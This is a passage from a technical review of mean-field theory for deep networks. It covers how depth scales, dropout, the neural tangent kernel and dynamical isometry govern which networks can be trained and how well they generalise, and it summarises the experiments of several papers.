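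The correlation scale ξc also describes how the product of the gradients from two inputs changes on the backward pass. By the same argument that gave χ for one input, each layer multiplies this product by σw² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which is the slope of the correlation map. In the chaotic erf network, once the inputs are uncorrelated, each layer multiplies the product by 0.955 and each squared gradient by 1.103. The cosine similarity of the two gradients therefore falls about 1,300-fold over 50 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues suspected that this matters for training, because a gradient step helps on similar examples only if their gradients point in similar directions.

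Huang and colleagues disputed this part of the theory for networks with dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training. In their simulations, the gradient product for two inputs followed the prediction only in the last few layers and then changed by a factor of χ per layer, as the squared gradient for a single input does. They conjectured that χ governs both quantities. Sampling noise is a likelier explanation. The product is a sum of terms with random signs, which do not cancel exactly at finite width. They leave a remainder proportional to the size of the gradients, which dominates once the true average is small enough. Huang and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the terms to reduce noise, but this removes the cancellation, so the sum measures the size of the gradients and not their agreement.

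### Experiments on trainable depth

To test the backward recursion, Schoenholz and colleagues built random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons and weight variances between 1 and 4. Using images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they measured the squared gradient of a classification loss in each layer. The gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, vanishing in the ordered regime and exploding in the chaotic one. Depth scales fitted to these curves agreed well with 1/|ln χ|, except near the boundary between the regimes, where they attributed the deviations mainly to finite size.

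They then asked which networks could be trained. They hypothesised that information about the input must reach the output and information about the gradient must reach the input, so the depth cannot be much larger than ξc. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with σw² between 1 and 4 and σb² fixed at 0.05. This range covers both phases. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (Bukva, de Gier and colleagues, 2023) fitted a polynomial to the critical line for tanh, which puts the boundary between the phases at σw² ≈ 1.76 for this bias variance.

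The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or RMSProp, a variant that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The learning rates, chosen by search, were 10⁻³ for SGD up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks, and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp. Training lasted between 200 and 14,000 steps.

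Measured by training accuracy, the greatest depth at which networks could be trained peaked around the edge of chaos. This limit was close to L = 6ξc on both datasets and with both training methods. By this rule, the ordered erf network in the table could be trained with up to about 48 layers and the chaotic one with up to about 130. The trainable networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached test accuracies of 98 per cent on MNIST and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10. Those nearer the edge of chaos also appeared to learn faster.

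The factor of 6 means that training still succeeds when the network has reduced a difference in correlation by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Schoenholz and colleagues did not derive it, and they remarked that it would be interesting to know why training still succeeds at that point. Three years later Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019), in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, still described the factor as ad hoc and unexplained.

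The value also seems to depend on the length of training. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same learning rates but ran SGD for 2,000 steps on MNIST, and RMSProp for 1,000 steps instead of 300. The rule L < 6ξc underestimated the trainable depth, as they noted it had in some of the longer runs of the original study. A limit of 12ξ∇ fitted better, including in runs on CIFAR-10 and with orthogonal weights. This doubles the limit for the ordered erf network to 96 layers, but the limit for the chaotic one stays at about 123.

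The two studies also disagree about why training fails in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues attributed the depth limit to ξc on both sides of the edge of chaos. Huang and colleagues found that 12ξc overestimates the trainable depth on the chaotic side. There ξc is longer than ξ∇, so exploding gradients appear to stop training at a shallower depth than the loss of correlation would. On the ordered side the two scales are equal, so this experiment cannot show which one limits depth.

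At ordinary depths the choice of initialisation matters much less. Pretorius and colleagues trained more than 12,000 ReLU networks of 2 to 20 layers on four image datasets, varying width, batch size, training method, learning rate and dropout. They compared the critical weight variance, given by He initialisation or its counterpart for dropout, with variances above and below it. Training speed and test accuracy did not differ significantly from those at the critical variance over a wide range, and only extreme variances did worse. This is compatible with the theory, which rules out training only at depths well beyond the depth scale.

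A deep network on the critical line does not always train well. Bukva and colleagues trained 100-layer tanh networks at many points along the line, and accuracy fell when the weight variance was too large. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) makes the stronger claim that points on the line are poorly trainable unless the bias variance is very small.

### How dropout removes the critical point

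Dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with some probability at every training step, and divides the remaining outputs by the probability of keeping a neuron, ρ, so that the average input to the next layer stays the same. Schoenholz and colleagues call ρ the "dropout rate", but at ρ = 0.99 dropout removes only one neuron in a hundred.

Each example gets its own random mask, the list of neurons that stay on. For a single input, the mask raises the mean square of a layer's outputs by a factor of 1/ρ, which has the same effect as raising the weight variance from σw² to σw²/ρ. For two inputs, the masks are independent and the average of the product of their outputs does not change. The signal size therefore grows while the covariance stays the same, and their ratio, the correlation, falls. Two copies of the same input leave the layer with a correlation of 1 − h, where

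h = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) · σw² E[φ²] / q*

and q* is the steady signal size with dropout. Since h is positive for any ρ below 1, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. No setting of the two variances gives an infinite ξc, and the sharp boundary between the phases disappears. As *Dropout Universality* points out, this depends on the independence of the masks: if both inputs shared one, identical inputs would stay identical.

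Even a little dropout strongly affects the erf network on the edge. Suppose we drop one per cent of the neurons and lower the weight variance from 1.360 to 1.347, so that σw²/ρ and q* keep their old values. One layer then reduces the correlation of two identical inputs from 1 to 0.991. Over many layers, the correlation settles at c* = 0.78, where the slope of the map is 0.931. The depth scale ξc therefore drops from infinity to 14 layers, and the limit on trainable depth, 6ξc, is 84 layers.

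Dropout doesn't affect squared gradients in the same way. The mask multiplies them by an average of 1/ρ, so their factor per layer is (σw²/ρ) E[φ′²], which is still exactly 1 in this example. Near the old critical line, gradients therefore keep their size with dropout but correlations do not, and Schoenholz and colleagues saw that this difference could be used to test which of the two limits the trainable depth.

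They repeated the MNIST experiment with ρ = 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Even the mildest dropout limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and 6ξc again predicted the trainable region well. So stable gradients are not enough for training when the network loses the correlations between its inputs. In similar experiments, Huang and colleagues found that the smaller of 12ξc and 12ξ∇ limited the trainable depth. This was 12ξc at small weight variances and 12ξ∇ at large ones.

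ReLU networks with dropout also need a corrected initialisation. With the usual σw² = 2, the signal size grows by a factor of 1/ρ per layer and eventually overflows. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, showed that σw² = 2ρ with zero biases keeps the signal size constant. For ρ = 0.5, a common choice, this gives σw² = 1, the same as Glorot and Bengio's rule for layers of equal width. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that this match may help explain why Glorot and Bengio's rule worked well with dropout before He initialisation existed.

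The corrected initialisation does not preserve the correlations. Their formula for ξc gives a depth limit of 6ξc ≈ 14 layers when one neuron in ten is dropped, and only about 5 layers when half are dropped. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks of various depths and keep probabilities from 0.1 to 1, the line 6ξc tracked the depth at which the loss on held-out data became poor, but it matched the training loss less closely. In ReLU networks with heavy dropout, 6ξc may therefore be a better guide to generalisation than to whether a network can be trained at all.

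The same paper predicts that gradients vanish even at σw² = 2ρ, with their mean square multiplied by ρ at each layer, because its backward formula leaves out the dropout mask. Huang and colleagues include the mask, which adds a factor of 1/ρ and cancels the predicted decay.

### Scaling laws for weak dropout

How fast ξc grows as dropout becomes weaker depends on whether the activation function is smooth. *Dropout Universality* derives the two cases by expanding the correlation map near c = 1. Let m = 1 − c, and suppose that the slope of the map at c = 1 equals 1. For a smooth function such as tanh or erf, one layer changes m to

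m_new = h + m − (g/2) m²

where g is the second derivative of the correlation map at c = 1. Dropout adds h in each layer, and the curvature of the map removes (g/2)m². They balance at m = √(2h/g), where the slope is 1 − √(2gh), so ξc is about 1/√(2gh). In the erf example g = 1/3 and h = 0.0091, which gives 13 layers, close to the 14 found from the full map.

ReLU has a kink at zero, which changes the power of m. If two signals are nearly equal, their typical difference is proportional to √m, and so is the fraction of neurons at which they fall on opposite sides of zero. In this fraction the squared difference between the outputs is of order m. The kink therefore contributes a term of order m^(3/2), larger than m² when m is small:

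m_new = h + m − κ m^(3/2)

with a constant κ of about 0.30 for ReLU. The balance is now at m = (h/κ)^(2/3), and ξc grows only as h^(−1/3). To make the depth scale ten times longer, one has to reduce h by a factor of 100 with a smooth activation function but by a factor of 1,000 with ReLU.

For smooth activation functions, dropout controls the depth scale once the slope at c = 1 is within about √(gh) of 1, so tuning the initialisation to bring the slope much closer to 1 gains little depth. With one per cent dropout in the erf network, √(gh) is 0.055.

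These results describe the network before training. In a twelve-layer ReLU network with a dropout probability of 0.001, the average correlation between different CIFAR-10 images at the last layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76 over 35 passes through the data, moving further from 0.98, the theoretical steady value at initialisation.

*Dropout Universality* uses the scaling laws to argue against spreading dropout evenly over the layers. For smooth activation functions, the loss of correlation per layer is proportional to √h, where h is the dropout strength. Doubling h in half of the layers and removing dropout from the rest therefore keeps total dropout the same but makes the average depth scale √2 times longer. This result doesn't depend on which layers keep dropout, but the paper chooses those near the input because an early mask disturbs more of the layers that follow.

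In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. Because the predicted depth scale does not depend on the block's position, this result supports the argument about early masks but not the scaling laws. Concentrating dropout near the input reduced the final test loss of fully connected networks by 18 to 35 per cent compared with uniform dropout at the same average rate. Measured at each run's lowest test loss, the reduction was only 1.4 to 2.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from less overfitting late in training.

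## Training speed and generalisation in the two phases

The depth scales describe whether signals and gradients can propagate through a network, but not how many steps training takes or how the trained network generalises to new inputs. For very wide networks, the latter two follow from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix with one row and one column per example.

### The neural tangent kernel

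Let s(a) be the output on input a of a network with a single output neuron, and let θₚ run over all weights and biases. The kernel is

Θ(a,b) = Σₚ (∂s(a)/∂θₚ) (∂s(b)/∂θₚ)

If Θ(a,b) is large, a parameter change that raises the output on a tends to raise it on b as well.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors r(b) = s(b) − y(b), where y(b) is the label of example b. A gradient descent step with learning rate η changes θₚ by −η Σ_b r(b) ∂s(b)/∂θₚ, so to first order the output on a changes by

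−η Σ_b Θ(a,b) r(b)

In a network of finite width, Θ changes as the parameters change. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that at infinite width Θ keeps its initial value throughout training, and that this value is the same for every random draw of the weights. The vector of errors after t steps is therefore (I − ηΘ)ᵗ times the initial vector, where I is the identity matrix.

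Each step therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the kernel Θ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. The learning rate has to stay below 2/λmax, or the error along the top eigenvector grows. Combette and colleagues explain that, at a rate of this order, the error along the slowest direction takes about κ = λmax/λmin steps to shrink, where κ is the kernel's condition number.

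The kernel builds up layer by layer:

Θ_new(a,b) = K_new(a,b) + f′(c) Θ(a,b)

The covariance K_new comes from the weights and biases that enter the new layer. The other term is the contribution of all earlier layers, multiplied by the slope of the correlation map. (Each weight here is σw/√N times a trainable number initialised from a standard Gaussian.) When a = b the slope is χ, so at a steady signal size the diagonal entries are q*(1 + χ + χ² + …), with one term per layer. As depth increases, these entries level off in the ordered phase, grow linearly on the edge of chaos, and grow exponentially in the chaotic phase.

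### A kernel matrix for two examples

For two training examples, dividing the kernel by its diagonal entry gives a matrix with rows (1, ϑ) and (ϑ, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1 + ϑ, which governs the sum of the two errors, and 1 − ϑ, which governs their difference, so the condition number is κ = (1 + ϑ)/(1 − ϑ).

Iterating the recursion for the three erf networks, with inputs that start at a correlation of 0.9, gives these values of ϑ, with κ in brackets:

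| Layers passed | (1.2, 0.1), χ = 0.882 | (1.360, 0.047), χ = 1 | (1.5, 0), χ = 1.103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 (19) | 0.90 (19) | 0.90 (19) |
| 20 | 0.95 (38) | 0.71 (6.0) | 0.35 (2.1) |
| 100 | 0.99999 (about 150,000) | 0.49 (2.9) | 0.00 (1.0) |
| Limit | 1 (infinite) | 1/3 (2) | 0 (1) |

With 100 layers, the ordered network learns the average of the two labels in a few steps but takes on the order of 150,000 steps to learn the difference between them. The chaotic network fits each example separately, all at the same rate.

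The limit on the edge is 1/3 because the correlation c approaches 1 slowly. After l layers, 1 − c is about 2/(gl), where g is the second derivative of the correlation map at c = 1, and the slope of the map is about 1 − 2/l. Setting Θ(a,b) = αl in the recursion gives α = q* − 2α, so α = q*/3. The diagonal entries grow as q*l, so the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries tends to 1/3.

The same matrix gives the prediction on a new input x. If a has label +1 and b has label −1, the fully trained network's output, averaged over initialisations, is

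(ϑ(x,a) − ϑ(x,b)) / (1 − ϑ(a,b))

In the chaotic phase the numerator tends to 0 and the denominator to 1, so the prediction tends to 0 for every new input, however closely it resembles a or b. In the ordered phase both tend to 0 at the same rate, so their ratio still depends on whether x is closer to a or b. A deep ordered network would therefore generalise if one could train it for long enough. On the edge of chaos the prediction also decays, but only as 1/l.

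### The theorem on order and chaos

These limits hold for a broad class of networks, as Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019), in *Order and Chaos*, proved. They rescaled the activation function and the inputs so that the signal size is 1 in every layer, and set the weight variance to 1 − β² and the bias variance to β². For twice-differentiable activation functions and a network of depth L, the normalised kernel then satisfies

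- 1 − C L χᴸ ≤ ϑ(a,b) ≤ 1 if χ < 1
- |ϑ(a,b)| ≤ C hᴸ, for some h < 1, if χ > 1 and a ≠ ±b

where C is a constant that can differ between the two cases. In the ordered phase every entry of the kernel matrix tends to the same constant, and in the chaotic phase the matrix tends to the identity.

ReLU needs a separate theorem because it is not differentiable at zero. A ReLU network is in the ordered phase for any positive β, but the bound on 1 − ϑ shrinks only as χ^(L/2). Jacot and colleagues suggest that this slower approach to a constant kernel gives ReLU a good compromise between training speed and generalisation. They add that their rates may not be tight, so the comparison with smooth functions is between two upper bounds.

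They also argued for moving slightly past the edge into chaos, because the kernel at the edge still has a large constant part, such as the 1/3 in the table. Layer normalisation can produce this shift. They tested the idea on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images. An ordered generator collapsed to a checkerboard pattern. After they changed the activation function, the parametrisation and the learning rates to reach the chaotic phase, it produced good images without batch normalisation. A generator has to give different outputs for different inputs, so this task favours chaos more than classification does.

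### Condition numbers and the experiments that test them

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) shows how κ changes with depth l for a training set of m examples. In the ordered phase, κ grows at least as fast as 1/(lχˡ). In the chaotic phase, it tends to 1 as depth increases. At the boundary between the phases, it tends to (m + 2)/2, which is 501 for a thousand examples. For ReLU with He initialisation, the limit is (m + 3)/3.

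Their measure of generalisation is how far the average prediction on new inputs has decayed towards zero. In the chaotic phase, this prediction decays as l(f′(c*)/χ)ˡ, with a depth scale ξ* given by 1/ξ* = 1/ξc + 1/ξ∇. For the chaotic erf network, ξ* is about 7 layers, shorter than both ξc (22 layers) and ξ∇ (10 layers).

To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only around 10 per cent test accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but generalisation was better. The boundaries followed ξ∇ on the ordered side and ξ* on the chaotic side. These networks had no pooling layer (a layer that averages over positions in the image). Without one, the kernel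 of a deep convolutional network behaves like that of a fully connected network.

The finding that deep chaotic networks can fit their training data seems to contradict Schoenholz and colleagues, who found a limit on trainable depth in both phases. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Schoenholz and colleagues used the same few rates for all weight variances, whereas Xiao and colleagues set the rate to a tenth of its theoretical value, which is proportional to 1/λmax. In the chaotic phase, λmax grows exponentially with depth. In the table's two examples, the largest stable rate in the chaotic network falls about 2,000-fold between 20 and 100 layers.

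Xiao and colleagues also found that a single dropout layer just before the output remedies the poor conditioning of the ordered phase. The layer acts like a constant δ added to the diagonal of the kernel. In the two-example matrix, this changes κ to (1 + δ + ϑ)/(1 + δ − ϑ), which stays finite even when ϑ reaches 1.

### Networks whose features barely move

When the kernel is fixed, the derivatives ∂s/∂θₚ keep their initial values. Training then only finds a weighted sum of features that the random initialisation supplied, so the kernel results do not cover how hidden layers learn new features from the data. Xiao and colleagues say that insufficient width, a large learning rate or a different parametrisation can take a network outside their theory.

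How closely a finite network follows neural tangent kernel theory depends on its phase. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, computed the neural tangent kernel of ReLU and tanh networks, most of them 50 to 500 neurons wide, over 200 random initialisations for each setting. In the ordered phase, the kernel varied little between initialisations at any depth, and training changed it only slightly. In the chaotic phase, its relative variance grew exponentially with the ratio of depth to width, and training changed it substantially, more so in deeper networks. At the boundary between the phases, the kernel's random variation was a fraction of its mean.

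The theory is most reliable where deep networks hardly train. The evidence for poor generalisation in the chaotic phase comes more from direct experiments, such as the one on CIFAR-10, than from the theorem. We also cannot tell from the kernel whether networks that learn features benefit from starting near χ = 1, or whether they end up there.

### Criticality at initialisation

*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) argues that, without residual connections or batch normalisation, gradient-based training of deep fully connected networks succeeds only at the critical point. The chaotic networks of Xiao and colleagues are a partial exception, because they fit the training data but do not generalise.

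Bukva and colleagues trained 100-layer tanh networks from different points on the edge of chaos to test whether the distribution of tanh's outputs also matters there. The network is almost linear when signals are small, and tanh saturates when they are large. The output distribution is closest to uniform between these extremes, at q* = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. This condition gives the line σb² = 0.822 − 0.359σw², which crosses the edge of chaos at (σw², σb²) = (2.00, 0.104). Bukva and colleagues conjectured that networks near this line can represent more functions and might perform better.

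The experiments support only part of the conjecture. On MNIST, with 784 neurons per layer, all points on the edge to the left of the crossing did equally well, except where the network was nearly linear, and accuracy did not peak at the crossing. With a learning rate of about 0.001, accuracy began to fall at a weight variance of about 2.5. With smaller rates, it began to fall at higher weight variances, up to about ten times that of the crossing. On CIFAR-10 the decline was gradual. Saturation of tanh explains this pattern without assuming that uniformity has a special benefit, and 40-layer networks with the non-saturating function Swish showed no such decline. At 300 layers, accuracy was poor everywhere away from the edge. Bukva and colleagues conclude that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

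*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* also studies initialisation, but uses a different predictor of trainability, which is how strongly the steady signal strength √q* responds to a change in the weight variance. For tanh, this susceptibility diverges only at (σw², σb²) = (1, 0). With a positive bias variance it has a finite peak, which shrinks as the bias variance grows. In networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons, the position of the peak correlated closely with the weight variance at which training began to succeed (0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10). The height of the peak correlated less strongly with the width of the trainable region (0.83 and 0.58, respectively).

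The 300-layer networks failed to train on MNIST within 10 passes through the data at a bias variance of about 0.006. But Bukva and colleagues trained wider networks of up to about 270 layers on the edge of chaos, at a bias variance of 0.05. The failure was therefore probably due as much to the networks' width, depth and training time as to the low susceptibility.

The same paper also measured how many layers the signal stays above its starting strength in untrained networks. These durations follow a power law near (1, 0), which is a statistical sign of a phase transition. Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that almost all such evidence comes from tanh, and shows that the type of critical behaviour depends on the activation function.

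At the point (1, 0), the limit of 1/3 from the table does not apply because q* = 0. Combette and colleagues show that the kernel instead becomes proportional to the correlation between the two inputs' pre-activations at the output. For tanh and sine networks, this follows from the power-law decay of signals and gradients at that point. The covariance after l layers is c/(Al), where A is 2 for tanh and 1 for sine, and the backward factor from layer L to layer l is about l/L. Each layer therefore contributes c/(AL) to the kernel, and the contributions of all L layers add up to c/A.

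This limiting correlation still depends on the inputs, so the kernel distinguishes between examples even at infinite depth. For inputs of moderate size, the correlation is close to their original cosine similarity. The network is then nearly linear, however, because a kernel equal to the cosine similarity is that of a linear model on normalised inputs. Combette and colleagues confirmed the proportionality on sine and tanh networks with 128 layers of 256 neurons and orthogonal weights. They compared kernels and correlations at initialisation, so their conclusions about learning again assume that the kernel stays fixed during training.

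### Criticality during and after training

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* argues that a network that starts at χ = 1 is unlikely to stay there, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. *Criticality & Deep Learning I* (2017), an early study, searched for power laws in feedforward networks, convolutional networks and autoencoders, and found them only in the autoencoders.

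The main evidence in favour comes from *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025), which examined 80 image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. It measured distance from criticality in two ways. One is an exponent λ₀, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network stretches a small input change, divided by the number of layers. The other is |1 − σ|, where σ is the ratio of average output activity to average input activity. All the networks had a positive λ₀, and those with values closer to zero were more accurate. In a regression, the two measures explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for measures of network size.

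Both measures differ from χ. The exponent depends on the direction stretched most, whereas χ is an average over directions. A single large square matrix of Gaussian weights with σw² = 1 has a mean squared stretch of 1 but a maximum stretch of 2, so a positive λ₀ does not imply that a network is in the chaotic phase. The ratio σ compares class scores with pixel values and changes whenever training rescales the scores. Vock and Meisel checked that the maximum stretch predicts accuracy without the division by depth. When they compared older and newer training recipes for the same architectures, the newer recipes raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 per cent, and most of the networks moved closer to criticality. Architecture therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but better training could still cause both changes.

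Their interventions are stronger evidence. They added a penalty α(λ₀ − λt)² to the loss, where λt is a target value and α sets the penalty's strength. On MNIST, this raised test accuracy for all four initialisation schemes they tried, with the best results near λ₀ = 0 and a moderate α. They then trained networks on a sequence of 2,000 two-class ImageNet tasks. With ordinary training, accuracy gradually fell while λ₀ rose. The penalty prevented this decline about as well as continual backpropagation, a method that resets rarely used neurons.

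In a third experiment, a generative model trained repeatedly on its own MNIST images. At about the 25th generation, λ₀ fell below zero and the images lost their variety. After 40 generations, a classifier used to test image quality scored 10 per cent without the penalty and 94.7 per cent with it. The penalty helped both where λ₀ would have risen and where it would have fallen. A general benefit from reducing sensitivity to the input would not explain both results. Except for the ImageNet tasks, however, these are small MNIST experiments, and they do not test whether a penalty could keep a large modern network near λ₀ = 0, or whether doing so would improve the network.

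Recurrent networks can cross the boundary between order and chaos during training. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a review, describes experiments on LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they remember. Without regularisation, gradient descent gradually increased the weights, and the network crossed the boundary several times. The validation loss was lowest at the first crossing into chaos and had further local minima at later crossings. According to the review, the loss can also drop without a crossing, when a network moves from one chaotic attractor to another.

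## Choosing a point on the edge of chaos

For tanh and similar functions, the edge of chaos is a line of settings, each with its own steady signal size q*. Every point on the line has χ = 1, so small distances and squared gradients keep their size. The points differ in how fast inputs that start further apart merge and in how unevenly the network stretches different directions.

### How correlations decay when χ = 1

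Let m = 1 − c again be the decorrelation of two inputs. For a smooth activation function without dropout, the second-order expansion of the correlation map near c = 1 is

m_new = χ m − κ m²,  with κ = ½ σw² q* E[φ″(√q* ζ)²]

Here κ is g/2, half the second derivative of the map at c = 1, and has nothing to do with the condition number of the same name. On the edge only the quadratic term changes m. Taking reciprocals turns the recursion into a sum:

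1/m_new = (1/m) · 1/(1 − κm) ≈ 1/m + κ

Each layer adds about κ to 1/m, so after l layers

m_l ≈ m₀ / (1 + κ m₀ l)

which is the form Caesar gives. For large l it tends to 1/(κl), whatever m₀ was. Hayou and colleagues proved this limit for a class of functions that includes tanh, Swish and ELU (which equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z).

The erf network on the edge, with q* = 0.5, has κ = 1/6. Two unrelated inputs, with correlation 0, reach a correlation of 0.94 after 100 layers and 0.9939 after 1,000. Two similar inputs, with correlation 0.9, reach 0.96 and 0.9943. Gradients keep their size throughout the network, but at the output the similar pair is hardly more correlated than the unrelated pair.

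ReLU does worse because its kink at zero, as in the scaling laws for dropout, replaces m² by m^(3/2), which is larger when m is small:

m_new ≈ m − s m^(3/2),  with s = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30

Now 1/√m grows by about s/2 per layer, so m approaches 4/(s²l²) = 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l². At 100 layers this is roughly 0.004, compared with 0.06 for unrelated inputs in the erf network. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) iterates the exact ReLU map and finds that 100 layers map every correlation between −1 and 1 into the interval from 0.996 to 1.

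They also explain why such a network is hard to train even if its gradients don't vanish. A function can be nearly constant and still have sizeable derivatives only if the derivatives vary sharply from one input to the next. Similar training examples then produce very different gradients, and what the early layers learn from one example is unlikely to carry over to another. The layers near the output, though, receive almost the same vector for every example, so they would need an enormous slope to separate the examples.

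No nonlinear activation function avoids the merging altogether. As Hayou and colleagues note, the correlation map leaves every correlation unchanged only if φ is linear. Making κ small slows the merging. For tanh, κ is about 2q*² at small q*, so inputs merge more slowly as (σw², σb²) approaches the corner (1, 0) of the phase diagram. Near that corner, however, the network is almost linear and its signal is close to zero.

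### Matching the point to the depth

To balance this trade-off, Hayou and colleagues suggest choosing the bias variance so that 1/κ is about equal to the depth L. On the edge, one layer changes a non-negative correlation by at most κ, so L layers then change it by at most κL, which is about 1. For tanh, this means that q* should fall roughly as 1/√L. Caesar arrives at a similar limit on the total compression by considering how much information about the similarity of two inputs survives, and uses it in Crinit, an initialisation rule for finite-width networks.

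To test their rule, Hayou and colleagues searched for the σb that gave tanh networks the best test accuracy on MNIST, trying only multiples of 0.02. The best value was 0.08 at 30 layers, where the rule gives 0.071, and 0.02 at 200 layers, where the rule gives 0.022. Both were the closest multiples to the rule's values, but the spacing was too coarse to test the rule precisely.

They also compared activation functions in networks of 200 layers with 300 neurons each, all initialised on the edge. After 100 passes through MNIST, test accuracy was 97.6 per cent for ELU, 97.2 for tanh and 93.6 for ReLU. The gap was much wider after 10 passes, when ReLU had reached only 66.8 per cent and ELU 96.1. On CIFAR-10 the final figures were 44.1 per cent for tanh and 36.6 for ReLU, while the paper gives both 45.8 and 47.8 for ELU. Networks that started in the ordered phase stayed at about 10 per cent on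 both datasets. Adding batch normalisation to the networks on the edge didn't help any of the three functions, and the tanh networks stopped learning.

ReLU comes last, as the decay rates predict. The rates don't explain why ELU learned so much faster than tanh, because m falls as 1/l for both.

### Dynamical isometry

The other difference between points on the line concerns the input-output Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input. It is a product over layers,

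J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes φ′ of one layer's neurons. The singular values of J are the factors by which the network stretches a small change in different directions. Their mean square is χᴸ. Setting χ = 1 therefore fixes the average stretch and says nothing about the spread: a few directions can grow a great deal while most shrink to almost nothing. A network in which all singular values are close to 1 has dynamical isometry.

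*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) derives the full distribution of singular values for wide networks and compares independent Gaussian weights with random orthogonal ones. An orthogonal weight matrix is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) multiplied by σw, so by itself it scales all directions equally.

The result is easiest to follow for functions whose slope is either 0 or 1. These include ReLU and "hard tanh", which equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside. Let p be the fraction of neurons with slope 1. Then χ = σw²p, and the edge is at σw² = 1/p. With orthogonal weights, the squared singular values of a single layer are 1/p for a fraction p of the directions and 0 for the rest, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − p)/p. A square Gaussian matrix brings in an extra variance of 1. In wide networks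 on the edge the variances add up over the layers, so for the squared singular values of J the variance is

- L/p with Gaussian weights
- L(1 − p)/p with orthogonal weights

With Gaussian weights, the variance is at least L for any activation function. Orthogonal weights help only if p is close to 1, but p is always ½ for ReLU. In a 200-layer ReLU network on the edge of chaos, the largest singular value is about 33 with Gaussian weights and about 23 with orthogonal weights, although the root mean square of the singular values is 1 for both.

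For hard tanh, p = erf(1/√(2q*)), which approaches 1 as the signal gets smaller. Choosing p ≈ 1 − 1/L keeps the total variance near 1 at any depth L. At 200 layers, a steady signal of q* ≈ 0.13 is small enough to do this.

Ordinary tanh behaves in much the same way. Near zero its squared slope is about 1 − 2z², whose variance is 8q*², or four times κ. Moving towards the corner of the phase diagram therefore both slows the merging of inputs and evens out the stretching. The stretching evens out only with orthogonal weights, but κ is the same for both kinds of weights because it depends only on averages that the choice of weights does not affect. Caesar also finds that finite networks with orthogonal weights vary less from one random draw to the next.

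Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers and 400 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10, all with χ = 1. They used tanh at σw² = 1.05 (where the network is nearly linear), tanh at σw² = 2, and ReLU. Theory predicted a clear advantage for orthogonal weights only in the first case, and they found one only in that case. The nearly linear tanh network with orthogonal weights learned orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. This ranking was the same for all four training methods. For the nearly linear network, the choice between Gaussian and orthogonal weights affected speed more than the choice of training method.

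They also measured how training time, defined as the number of steps needed to reach about 25 per cent accuracy, depends on depth L in orthogonal tanh networks. With the best learning rate, which was proportional to 1/L, training time grew only as √L. Because 25 per cent accuracy is low for a ten-class problem, the result describes how fast learning starts.

Networks with a small but nonzero q* learned fastest and generalised best, even though networks with q* nearer to zero began closer to perfect isometry. Later in training, the singular values were closer together in the networks that had started with the larger q*.

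### Ten thousand layers without normalisation

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended these ideas to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter of weights at every position of an image. The boundary between order and chaos is the same as in fully connected networks, but a convolution also mixes neighbouring positions. With ordinary random filters, each layer averages the covariances over nearby positions, so differences between parts of the image disappear with depth even at χ = 1. Patterns of each spatial frequency have their own depth scale, and only spatially uniform patterns survive to arbitrary depth.

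The effect shows up in test accuracy. Networks of up to several thousand layers with orthogonal filters of this ordinary kind fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but the deeper ones generalised worse. The deepest, with 8,192 layers, was barely more accurate on the test set than a fully connected network.

Their remedy, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, sets all filter weights to zero except those at the centre, which form an orthogonal matrix. The network initially handles each position separately, as a fully connected network would, and no spatial pattern fades. Training can later make the other weights nonzero.

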